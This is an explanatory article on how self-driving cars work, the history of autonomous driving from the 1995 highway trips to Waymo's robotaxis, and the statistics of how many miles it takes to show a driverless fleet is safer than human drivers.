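# Pace of deployment versus robustness in autonomous vehicle development

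## How self-driving cars work and what it means to deploy one

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and watches the road without needing a person ready to take over. Such cars have been in public service since 2020, when Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began carrying passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody at the wheel.

Every developer of a self-driving car must at some point decide whether to release software that drives well most of the time but still fails now and then, in ways the engineers only partly understand. The developer must also decide which roads the car will use and whether a person should sit in it and supervise. Robustness is how rarely a driving system fails dangerously across the conditions it meets, including rare and unforeseen ones. Pace of deployment is how soon the developer puts the system on public roads,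 and how fast it then expands the fleet and the area it covers and raises its speeds.

### One driving cycle

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 miles per hour down a city street at dusk, and a woman steps out from between two parked vans 20 metres ahead. The car's software repeats a cycle of steps several times a second. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as a chain that runs from sensors to detection, prediction, planning and then control.

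The car first senses the street with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and uses satellite positioning to locate itself. Errors can start at this stage, because a van hides the woman or the light is too poor for a camera to distinguish her coat from the asphalt. For driving models that combine images with language, Humnabadkar and colleagues report performance losses of 20 to 30 percent in low light and 15 to 25 percent in heavy rain. Those are mostly research models, so the percentages may not apply to a robotaxi with lidar, but darkness and rain degrade any camera's images.

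Next, the software has to identify objects in the measurements and label them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in which, because of poor light and partial cover, the software cannot reliably classify what it has detected as a pedestrian, a stationary object or something unknown, and the car responds late. Something similar happened in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the paper's summary of the federal investigation, the system detected her about six seconds before impact but kept switching her label among vehicle, bicycle and unknown, so the later steps never produced a workable plan to avoid her.

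The software uses an object's label to predict what the object will do. A pedestrian at the kerb may walk on, stop or turn back, while a mailbox won't move. Even when the software labels a pedestrian correctly, it can still wrongly predict that she will wait for the car to pass.

Planning then selects a path and a speed based on the forecasts. Engineers face a trade-off when they tune the planner. If it brakes hard for every doubtful shape, the car will stop for plastic bags and risk rear-end crashes, but if it waits for near-certainty, the car will brake late for people. Finally, control turns the plan into a steering angle and brake pressure, though on a wet road the car may still fail to follow a correct plan.

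All of this has to happen within 100 to 200 milliseconds for the car to drive safely, according to Humnabadkar and colleagues. At 25 miles per hour, the car covers about 2 metres in 200 milliseconds, and hard braking on a dry road (assume 7 metres per second squared) takes another 9, so it stops well short of the woman. If the software needs a full second to identify her, the car stops roughly where she stands. If it needs 1.5 seconds, the car hits her at about 20 miles per hour, even though nothing broke and every step eventually gave the right answer.

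Some developers combine the steps. Nvidia's PilotNet, an early example, used a single neural network to turn camera pixels into a steering command. The same kinds of mistake can occur in such a network, but engineers will probably find them harder to locate.

### Who watches the road

Many cars on sale can steer and brake by themselves on a highway, and many people call them self-driving. Engineers distinguish them from robotaxis by who must watch the road. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving features into six levels, a scheme it shares with the International Organization for Standardization. Their joint 2021 standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems for on-road motor vehicles*, sold by iTeh Standards, covers only features that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. The standard excludes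 automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 3 | Drives, within stated conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
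| 4 | Drives, within stated conditions, and stops safely by itself if it cannot go on | Rides as a passenger, or is not in the car |
| 5 | The same as Level 4, anywhere a person could drive | Rides as a passenger, or is not in the car |

A Level 2 feature assists the driver by steering and braking, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human watching the road. Levels 3 and 4 work only within stated conditions, while Level 5 has no such limits. Robotaxis are Level 4.

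Levels 3 and 4 differ in how the system responds when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system must reach a "minimal risk condition", the standard's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. According to the text from iTeh Standards, the car may stop on the shoulder or in its current lane, so a robotaxi can meet the definition and still block an ambulance.

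Carmakers and suppliers have tried to blur the line between Levels 2 and 3 with names like "Level 2-Plus". Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels, rejected the term in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021): "There are no in-betweens!" She said that if a person has to keep watching a feature because it sometimes makes mistakes, it is not an automated driving system, even if it otherwise does all the driving. She placed the 2021 versions of Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise at Level 2.

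An automation level describes the job that the designers leave to the human, not how well the system drives. A driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver, and a robotaxi can be Level 4 even if it drives clumsily. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, treats a feature's level and its stated conditions as a promise from the developer to the public. Whether the developer keeps that promise depends on how robust the system is.

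### The operating domain

The stated conditions make up the operating domain, which the industry calls the "operational design domain". They are the roads, speeds, weather and hours the engineers designed the system for. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives freeway traffic jams as one example and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as another.

A developer can reduce failures without improving the software by narrowing the domain, for example to exclude heavy rain or left turns across fast traffic. But a robotaxi that cannot reach the airport loses those fares. Conditions can also change during a ride. If fog takes the car outside its domain, a Level 4 system has to detect this and bring the car to a safe stop. Even a domain limited to dry city streets by day still includes mattresses in the road, parades and police officers who wave traffic through a red light.

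### From the test track to paying passengers

Robotaxi developers usually release in steps, and each step removes a protection. They first test on a closed track, where engineers stage the hazards and no member of the public is at risk. They then test on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle whose job is to take over when the system errs. Some firms instead use a "safety monitor", who sits in the passenger seat and has fewer controls. Crash counts from this step reflect the software and the human together, so they understate how often the software alone would have crashed.

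The developer then removes the safety driver and begins to accumulate rider-only miles, which are miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle. The car first drives empty or with employees aboard, and later takes paying passengers.

Developers then expand the service to more streets, more hours and higher speeds. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car that needed 9 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour needs about 36 from 50. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and first offered freeway rides to some of its riders in November 2025.

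California legally requires manufacturers to follow the steps in order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules that the department adopted on 28 April 2026. According to the trade publication Automotive Fleet, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and other light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

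A driverless car can still get human help from a distance. In the SAE International interview, Wendling gives the example of a robotaxi blocked by a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car signals a person in an operations centre. If that person sends instructions and the car drives itself, this is remote assistance. If the person steers and brakes over a wireless link, it is remote driving, and by Wendling's reading a car that depends on it counts as Level 3. The distinction matters in practice because a remote driver needs a fast, unbroken connection, while a car that has only asked for advice can wait for the answer.

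Driver assistance reaches the road in far fewer steps. A carmaker sells it to private buyers, who use it from the day they drive home. There is no driverless step because the owner has to watch the road throughout, in effect doing the safety driver's job without the training. The carmaker can then change the software in cars it has already sold by sending wireless, or "over-the-air", updates. In May 2021, for instance, Tesla announced that it would use a cabin camera already fitted to its Model 3 and Model Y to check that drivers were paying attention. Until then the cars had checked for hands on the steering wheel, which owners could defeat by hanging a weight on it, as Wendling told SAE International. Such updates can make a very large number of cars safer or more dangerous within days.

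Companies now also repair many safety defects through software updates. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must fix it free of charge and report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. In a software recall, the fix is an update, usually installed without a visit to a workshop. This is legally a recall, just as replacing a cracked axle is, so the number of recalls a company has issued is a poor measure of how dangerous its cars are.

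### Why pace and robustness are separate

Slow developers are often careful, but slow deployment doesn't guarantee robust software, and fast deployment isn't always dangerous. A firm could keep a dozen cars on one suburban loop for eight years and send them out only on dry days. Its software would have been tested in so few conditions that a fallen branch on the first wet night might defeat it. A carmaker with an automated parking valet, confined to walking pace inside mapped garages, could ship the feature in a hundred thousand cars within a year and see hardly any dangerous failures. At that speed the car can stop almost at once, and a stopped car in a garage endangers almost nobody.

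The pace of deployment and the robustness of the software both affect how many people get hurt. The expected number of dangerous failures is the failure rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven. A system with one dangerous failure per million miles will have about one a year in a fleet that drives 20,000 miles a week. If the fleet grows to 2 million miles a week, the same software will have about two a week. So a developer that wants to expand a hundredfold without causing more harm has to make the software a hundred times more robust as the fleet grows.

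### How often human drivers crash

Judging whether a failure rate is acceptable requires a benchmark, usually human drivers. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 39,254 deaths on US roads in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, which is one death for every 84 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10. The agency's estimate for January to June 2026 is 1.02, as reported in FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), though a half-year figure is not fully comparable with full-year figures.

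Crashes are far more common than deaths. NHTSA estimates that there were 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 2024 over 3.294 trillion miles, or about 1.9 per million miles. That rate is not comparable to a robotaxi company's crashes divided by its miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A National Safety Council table lists 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, which makes 3.3 crash involvements per million vehicle miles, or about one every 300,000 miles.

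Even this is a rough benchmark. It averages over rural highways and city streets, trucks and motorcycles, and sober and drunk drivers. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver account for 30 percent of the deaths. It also leaves out crashes that drivers never report to the police. NSC puts the total with unreported crashes at 13.1 million, about twice the official count, while robotaxi operators must report to NHTSA some minor crashes that a private driver would not report.

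California's 50,000 test miles per phase are about a sixth of the distance an average vehicle covers between police-reported crashes. A car that drove no better than an ordinary person would therefore most likely finish a phase without such a crash, and a much worse one might too.

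## From the highway runs of the 1990s to the first robotaxis

In 1995 two university teams, from Munich and Pittsburgh, took cars on long highway trips and let computers do most of the steering. The public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. It took 25 years partly because handling the rare events that the 1995 teams had left to a human turned out to be most of the work. But for much of that time hardly anyone was funding driverless cars either, because carmakers and governments could get the same technology into use much sooner as driver assistance.

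### Munich to Odense, 1995

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, began working with Daimler-Benz in the late 1980s under PROMETHEUS, a European research programme. The carmakers' senior managers did not accept autonomous driving as an official goal of the programme until 1991. Dickmanns (2015) recalls in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* that the officer who licensed military vehicles watched the group's work for six years before he let its test van onto public roads in 1992, always with a safety crew aboard.

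The group's next vehicle was VaMP, a Mercedes sedan with cameras and about 60 small processors. Its software predicted where lane markings and other vehicles should appear in the next image, searched for them there, and used the errors in its predictions to correct its estimates of position and speed. Searching only the likely parts of each image let the slow computers of the time keep up. The most useful sign of another vehicle was the dark area underneath it.

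In 1994, VaMP and a sister car drove more than 1,000 kilometres on motorways around Paris at up to 130 km/h, with guests aboard. Once, when VaMP pulled out to pass a bus, the bus pulled out as well. VaMP eased off, followed the bus in the centre lane, then moved one lane further left and passed it. A safety driver approved each lane change by setting the indicator, and Dickmanns cautions that such manoeuvres worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

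In November 1995, the team drove VaMP to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark, and back. The car covered more than 1,600 kilometres under computer control, at speeds of up to 180 km/h, and needed no human help for about 95 percent of the distance attempted. Its longest stretch without intervention was about 160 kilometres, but the average was only about 9 kilometres.

Many of the interruptions happened at construction sites. German road crews lay yellow lane markings over the white ones, and VaMP's black-and-white cameras could not distinguish the two, so the software disengaged. If it restarted automatically, it failed again, and the safety driver had to steer until the roadworks ended.

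The safety driver also did work that the 95 percent figure does not reflect. According to the project's web page, *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the car made more than 400 lane changes, but the human triggered them because the software did not monitor the road behind. At top speed, the human also had to look out for distant obstacles. Under the later SAE levels, this was Level 2 driver assistance. The page's main recommendation was that the next version detect its own errors at every stage, from finding edges in an image to deciding what to do. A car without a safety driver needs that ability because no human is watching for errors.

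The partners separated in 1996. Dickmanns wanted to build a more capable vision system that could handle unmarked and unpaved roads, and he found partners for it in American defence research. Daimler preferred simpler camera systems for driver assistance, an understandable choice given that the experimental vision system still cost more than the Mercedes that carried it.

### Pittsburgh to San Diego, 1995

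Four months before VaMP's trip, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in Navlab 5, a 1990 Pontiac minivan. They had built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000 (Crowe and Jochem, 2015, *Back to the Future*). No sponsor would fund their trip, so the team sold T-shirts for $10 each to help pay for food and hotels.

Pomerleau's earlier program, ALVINN, was a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that ALVINN could learn a road in under five minutes and then drive at up to 20 miles per hour. By late 1994 he thought he had taken the approach about as far as it would go, and he wrote a replacement, RALPH, in a few months.

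RALPH converted the camera image into a view from above and tried different curves on it. It chose the curve along which the edges in the image looked sharpest, because lane markings, tyre ruts, pavement joints and the shoulder run parallel to the road. So the program could often follow a road even where the paint had worn away.

The computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent. *Navlab 5*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, confirms that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, which makes the minivan Level 1 in SAE terms. They also took the wheel when the software failed in low sun, in shadows or on fresh asphalt without markings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

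Pomerleau and Jochem quickly turned RALPH into a product. They founded a company that sold a version of it to warn drivers of commercial vehicles when they were drifting out of their lane. A warning device can be wrong occasionally because the driver is still steering and a false alarm is only a brief annoyance. A driverless car with the same error rate would run off the road.

### How far 98 percent is from a human driver

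The 98.2 percent is a share of distance. It doesn't show how often a human had to take over, or what would have happened if no one had. The researchers steered for 52 miles in all, which could mean a few long stretches of unmarked road or hundreds of brief corrections.

An average vehicle in the United States is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. The table compares that rate with how often Navlab 5 would have crashed without takeovers if every takeover prevented a crash, under three assumptions about the length of a takeover.

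| Length of each takeover | Number of takeovers | Miles between takeovers | Improvement needed to reach 300,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | about 5 | about 550 | about 550 times |
| 1 mile | 52 | about 55 | about 5,500 times |
| 0.1 mile | 520 | about 5.5 | about 55,000 times |

So the same 98.2 percent is consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of 100. The figures in the last column are too high in one respect, because many takeovers would not have ended in a crash. If only one in ten would have, the middle row falls from 5,500 to 550. But the figures are also too low because the humans did all the braking, and the count leaves out the crashes they avoided with the pedals. They would also be higher for crashes that cause an injury, since most police-reported crashes injure nobody and an average driver goes considerably further than 300,000 miles between those that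 do.

A second crossing, twenty years later, shows that the share of miles a car drives itself is a poor measure of progress. In 2015 the parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York with software from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off. The car drove itself for 99 percent of the 3,400 miles, about one percentage point more than Navlab 5. But it controlled its speed as well as its steering, and it handled traffic circles and bridges. Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* mentions two interventions, one in a construction zone and one when the car would not move into a busy left lane. If those were the only two, the car averaged 1,700 miles per intervention. VaMP had also struggled with roadworks two decades earlier.

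### The automated highway of 1997

While the universities worked on smarter cars, the US government was also considering building automation into the roads. In 1991 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to have a fully automated road or test track in operation by 1997, but it did not fund the research until 1995. The research led to a public demonstration in August 1997 on the car-pool lanes of Interstate 15 in San Diego. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997) report in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* that 21 vehicles drove 4,468 automated miles during the event.

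The University of California, Berkeley, ran a platoon of eight Buicks, 6.5 metres apart, which steered by magnets in the road surface and exchanged data by radio. Tight spacing fits more cars into a lane. The engineers argued that tight spacing was also safer, because if one car's speed control failed, that car would bump its neighbour before their speeds differed much. But the cars had no sensors for obstacles, so the plan relied on barriers and vehicle inspections to keep the lane clear.

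Carnegie Mellon's vehicles could mix with ordinary traffic, so they could be introduced one at a time on existing roads, whereas platoons needed their own lanes. Two cars and two city buses used RALPH to stay in their lanes, tracked other vehicles by radar and steered around an orange construction barrel. But the organisers had scripted the runs to make lane changes easy, and when they wanted a car's escape lane to be blocked, they simulated the traffic.

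The demonstration finished on schedule and within budget, and the engineers expected to spend the next five years building and testing a prototype. Instead, the department moved its money to nearer-term safety research, chiefly devices that warn drivers, and reduced or postponed much of the work on full automation. Thorpe and his co-authors attributed this to politics and funding priorities rather than technical failure, though they had built the demonstration and so had an interest in that explanation. Within about two years, both Daimler and the US government had chosen driver assistance over driverless cars.

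### The desert races

Military money restarted the work. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) could award prizes of up to $10 million for research with military uses, according to its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004). It offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross the Mojave Desert with no human aboard or at the controls. A safety driver could no longer take over when the software failed, so one serious failure ended the run.

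No vehicle came close to finishing the DARPA Grand Challenge in March 2004. The best, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, covered 7.4 miles of the 142-mile course. Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* recounts that Sandstorm misjudged a switchback by six inches and ran off the edge of the road. Its wheels spun until the rubber caught fire. Sandstorm failed even though the team had mapped some 50,000 square miles around the race corridor and had human experts help plan the route.

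Some of the other vehicles followed their satellite waypoints accurately but could not sense obstacles, while others stopped for obstacles that did not exist. Several of the entrants would have looked nearly ready if the race had been only five miles long. After the first five miles, the course became much harder, with steep, narrow slopes, according to Thomas Strat, DARPA's deputy manager for the event (Route Fifty, *Robot racers*, 2004).

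Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a new course of 132 miles, and all but one of the 23 finalists beat Sandstorm's 2004 distance. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours 54 minutes. Sandstorm came second, averaging 18.6 miles per hour, according to Carnegie Mellon Today's *Sandstorm and H1ghlander Take Second and Third in DARPA Grand Challenge*. In Route Fifty's *Stanford grabs DARPA Grand Challenge purse* (2005), DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, compared the result to the Wright brothers' first flight, which "proved it could be done". He may not have meant it this way, but the comparison was also apt because dependable airlines came decades after that flight.

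DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic, which the desert course had lacked. It sent robots around the streets of a disused air base in California among cars with professional drivers. The robots had to obey traffic rules, wait their turn at junctions and park. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. Two robots, from MIT and Cornell, collided at low speed. The streets still had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, which account for much of the difficulty of driving in a real city.

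### From Google's project to Phoenix

Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009 and staffed it largely from the DARPA teams. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team, ran it, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon later took over. The engineers' early goals were to drive 100,000 miles on public roads and to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. They met both goals by late 2010.

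At that point the project's cars were far more capable than those used for the trips of 1995. They controlled their speed as well as their steering, used lidar and detailed maps that had not existed in 1995, and could cross parts of San Francisco. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software, took a test ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He found it perfect and thought a product was very close.

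The public service took another six years. During that time, Google gave up on selling highway driver assistance and decided to build only cars that needed no human driver. The project became the company Waymo in 2016 and began testing without anyone in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017. A paid service followed in December 2018, but with safety drivers. In October 2020, Waymo opened rides with no human driver to the general public in a few Phoenix suburbs with wide streets and little rain. Ten years after the ten 100-mile routes, this first service covered only a small and easy part of the driving people do.

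### The long tail

Most driving consists of a few common situations, like following a lane or stopping behind another car. Engineers encounter these early in testing and fix what goes wrong. The rest, which engineers call the long tail, consists of a very large number of situations that each come up rarely, such as a bus pulling out just as the car starts to pass it. Each one matters little by itself, but together they can cause most of the remaining failures.

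Suppose 10,000 kinds of unusual event can cause a self-driving system to fail, and each kind occurs about once every 10 million miles. The system will fail about once every 1,000 miles, or about 1,000 times if its test fleet drives a million miles. Because some of those failures will be repeats, they will involve only about 950 kinds of event. If engineers fix every kind the fleet encountered, the failure rate will fall by less than a tenth. To reach one failure per 300,000 miles, they would have to fix all but about 33 of the 10,000 kinds.

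Real events are less evenly spread, so the first fixes improve reliability much more than this and the later ones less. But making a system ten times more reliable generally means handling events that are about ten times rarer, and a fleet has to drive about ten times as far to encounter them.

The problem arose early, with ALVINN. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, explained that a typical four-minute training run contained few if any passing cars, so the network could steer erratically when one appeared. He modelled how such events would look and added them to the training data. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour. Generalisation is the main way around the arithmetic above, because a system that generalises doesn't have to meet each kind of event on the road before it can cope.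 It is much harder to know how well it generalises to events that no engineer thought of.

Failures can also emerge slowly in places where nobody expects anything new. By 1997, driverless trucks at a pavement test site in Nevada had covered more than 800,000 kilometres in total, following a buried cable around a 2.9-kilometre oval. Thorpe and his co-authors describe a spot where the installers had laid the cable slightly out of line. The trucks swayed there on every lap until they had worn grooves in the asphalt and become difficult to control. The traffic also dragged the cable along inside its conduit until it snapped. The designers had duplicated the sensors and controllers and removed almost every hazard of ordinary roads, but these faults took many thousands of laps to appear.

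### The march of nines

In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his time at Tesla, from 2017 to 2022, had been a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, and the next steps are 99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on. He said each nine takes about the same amount of work as the one before, even though the percentage gain is smaller. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in five years, with more to go.

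Because of the long tail of rare events, each tenfold gain in reliability needs about ten times the miles. Each nine can still take the same amount of work if the developer's capacity to find those events also grows tenfold each time, through larger fleets or better simulation. A company whose fleet stays the same size should expect each nine to take longer than the last.

Karpathy's estimate can be applied to the middle row of the Navlab table, where an improvement of 5,500 times is between three and four nines and would take six to nine years at his pace. This is very rough, because he was speaking from memory and did not define what his nines measured. Navlab 5 also only had to steer, mostly on highways, while Waymo's cars had to do all the driving on city streets. But the result is close to the 11 years between the start of Google's project and the Phoenix service, and well short of 25.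 The long tail can probably account for the decade after 2009. Scarce funding for driverless cars, slow computers and poor sensors seem to better explain most of the years before that.

Karpathy learned to distrust demonstrations, and told Patel that he is now "very unimpressed by demos", especially when the developer has chosen what to show. He expects a wide gap between demonstration and product wherever failures can do serious harm, including in production software, where one coding error can expose the personal data of millions of people.

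Patel objected that much of the lost decade went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have when a project begins, so a developer starting today would skip several of the nines. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the newer models still make many mistakes and nobody knows quite what they have learned. He also denied that self-driving was finished, saying that as of 2025 the fleets were small and uneconomic and people in remote centres still helped the cars. He admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

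### Missed launch dates

Between 2015 and 2019, five of the most prominent developers either publicly said when their driverless cars would arrive or made plans that assumed a date.

| Company | Promise or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In March 2015 Urmson said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in part of one metropolitan area |
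| Ford | In August 2016 it promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services in 2021 | Ford launched no such car, and in 2022 it closed Argo AI, its self-driving venture |
| Tesla | In October 2016 Elon Musk promised a hands-free trip from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla did not make the trip in 2017, and its first robotaxis started in 2025 with safety monitors aboard |
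| General Motors | In November 2017 it told investors that its subsidiary Cruise would launch robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise postponed the launch and first offered the public driverless rides in 2022 |
| Uber | In November 2017 it agreed to buy as many as 24,000 Volvos for a self-driving fleet between 2019 and 2021 | Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, before it had carried any passengers without a safety driver |

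Google came closest to meeting its deadline, about a year late by Urmson's own measure, but people his son's age still needed driving licences almost everywhere. When Ford closed Argo, it moved its spending to driver assistance, as Daimler had done in 1996.

The companies had working prototypes when they named these dates. People who see a good prototype can underestimate the remaining work, as Karpathy did after his ride in Palo Alto, because the car already does nearly everything a passenger would see on an ordinary trip. A date based on that impression leaves time for perhaps one more nine of reliability.

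Pomerleau, who had taken the wheel whenever his software failed in 1995, made more cautious forecasts. In 2015 he recalled that, at the time of the Navlab trip, his team had thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. He also guessed in 2015 that commercially available autonomous vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" off. Waymo's service opened in Phoenix five years later, though passengers could hire the cars but not buy them.

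## How much driving it takes to show that a system is safe

The developers who missed their launch dates could see how well their prototypes drove on an ordinary day, but not how often the cars would kill someone, because even human drivers do that only about once every 84 million miles. A fleet three times as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 70 percent chance of driving its first 10 million miles without a death. No test programme can supply enough driving to fully prove that cars are safe before release, so most of the miles have to come from cars that already carry the public.

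### The failure-free formula

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the nonprofit policy research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a test fleet would have to drive to show that a system is safe. They began with the most favourable case, in which the fleet never kills anyone.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through that mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − F)ⁿ, if what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. A clean record is convincing only if a fleet no safer than human drivers would be unlikely to produce it. For a confidence level C, that chance should be no more than 1 − C. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

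n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. (For events this rare, the distance required at 95 percent confidence is almost exactly three divided by the rate.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

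The 95 percent means that a fleet with the human death rate would have had only one chance in 20 of driving 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe. This makes the test very hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would fail 19 times out of 20, and even a fleet ten times safer would fail about one time in four. A more general version of the formula allows a fleet to pass after a death, but one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

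### Measuring the rate and beating the human one

Driving without any deaths only establishes an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, researchers have to observe some deaths, and the random variation in a count is roughly its square root. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers.

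Suppose instead that the fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers and the developer wants to demonstrate it. The fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of producing a statistically significant result at 95 percent confidence. For an 80 percent chance, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for reported injuries and reported crashes at the same confidence level.

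| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

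They considered these figures optimistic because they had assumed the human rate was known exactly, but many crashes and injuries go unreported. The death rate also fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a fleet that is safer than human drivers now may not be safer than human drivers ten years later.

Kalra told Congress in 2017 that nobody had a proven, practical way to determine a driverless car's safety before widespread use (*Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*). She suggested letting developers deploy a small number of vehicles first and raising the limit once those had proved safe.

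Fleets have since grown beyond the hundred-car example, but they did so by carrying passengers. Waymo reported 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and passed 200 million in February 2026. Even this mileage provides little evidence about deaths. At the 2024 human rate, 170.7 million miles would result in about two deaths, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have roughly a one in eight chance of causing none.

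### What shortens the task

Showing a difference in safety takes far fewer miles when the outcome is more common, as the table shows, or when the difference is large. If the fleet's death rate were half the human rate, instead of a fifth lower, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give about 1.1 billion miles rather than 11 billion. The 1.1 billion figure is probably somewhat low, because the formula uses an approximation that works poorly for small numbers of deaths.

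For small counts, statisticians can use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number of events is m, the probability of exactly k events is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!.

If human drivers on a robotaxi's streets have 1.6 crashes per million miles in which an airbag inflates (a figure assumed for this example), a fleet no better than those drivers should have 16 over 10 million miles. The chance that such a fleet would have 3 or fewer is 0.00009, or less than 1 in 10,000, so luck would be a poor explanation for a count of 3. But the chance of 12 or fewer is about 1 in 5, so a count of 12, which is 25 percent below the expected number, would show very little. Making the same 25 percent reduction convincing would take something like 100 million miles, with 120 crashes against an expected 160.

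Researchers were able to compare Waymo's injury crashes with those of human drivers after only 7.1 million rider-only miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that they estimated an 80 percent reduction. By 56.7 million miles, they could split the comparison into eleven types of crash. Such studies are possible only for operators that publish their mileage, because a crash rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven.

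The Poisson calculation can also create false confidence. If the true human rate in the example is 1.0 rather than 1.6, the expected number of crashes falls to 10, and the chance of 3 or fewer rises to about 1 in 100. An error in the benchmark can matter more than random variation in the count. Crashes also may not be independent, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and one faulty release can cause a cluster of them.

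A low rate of common crashes also doesn't show that deaths will be rare. A car that brakes gently and keeps its distance will avoid many minor collisions, but it may still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. Human drivers have roughly one death for every 170 reported crashes, but there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio from a machine that makes different mistakes.

This difference was central to a dispute in late 2025. Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times that Waymo's results, after roughly 100 million miles, resembled a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment plainly works. Michael Barnard, who says he is not a statistician, objected in CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* that deaths are too rare to judge from so few miles, and that the cars had driven in only some cities and conditions. Slotkin's case is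 strong for airbag crashes and injuries where Waymo operates, but Barnard is right about deaths and about cities with different weather and traffic.

### How far old miles still count

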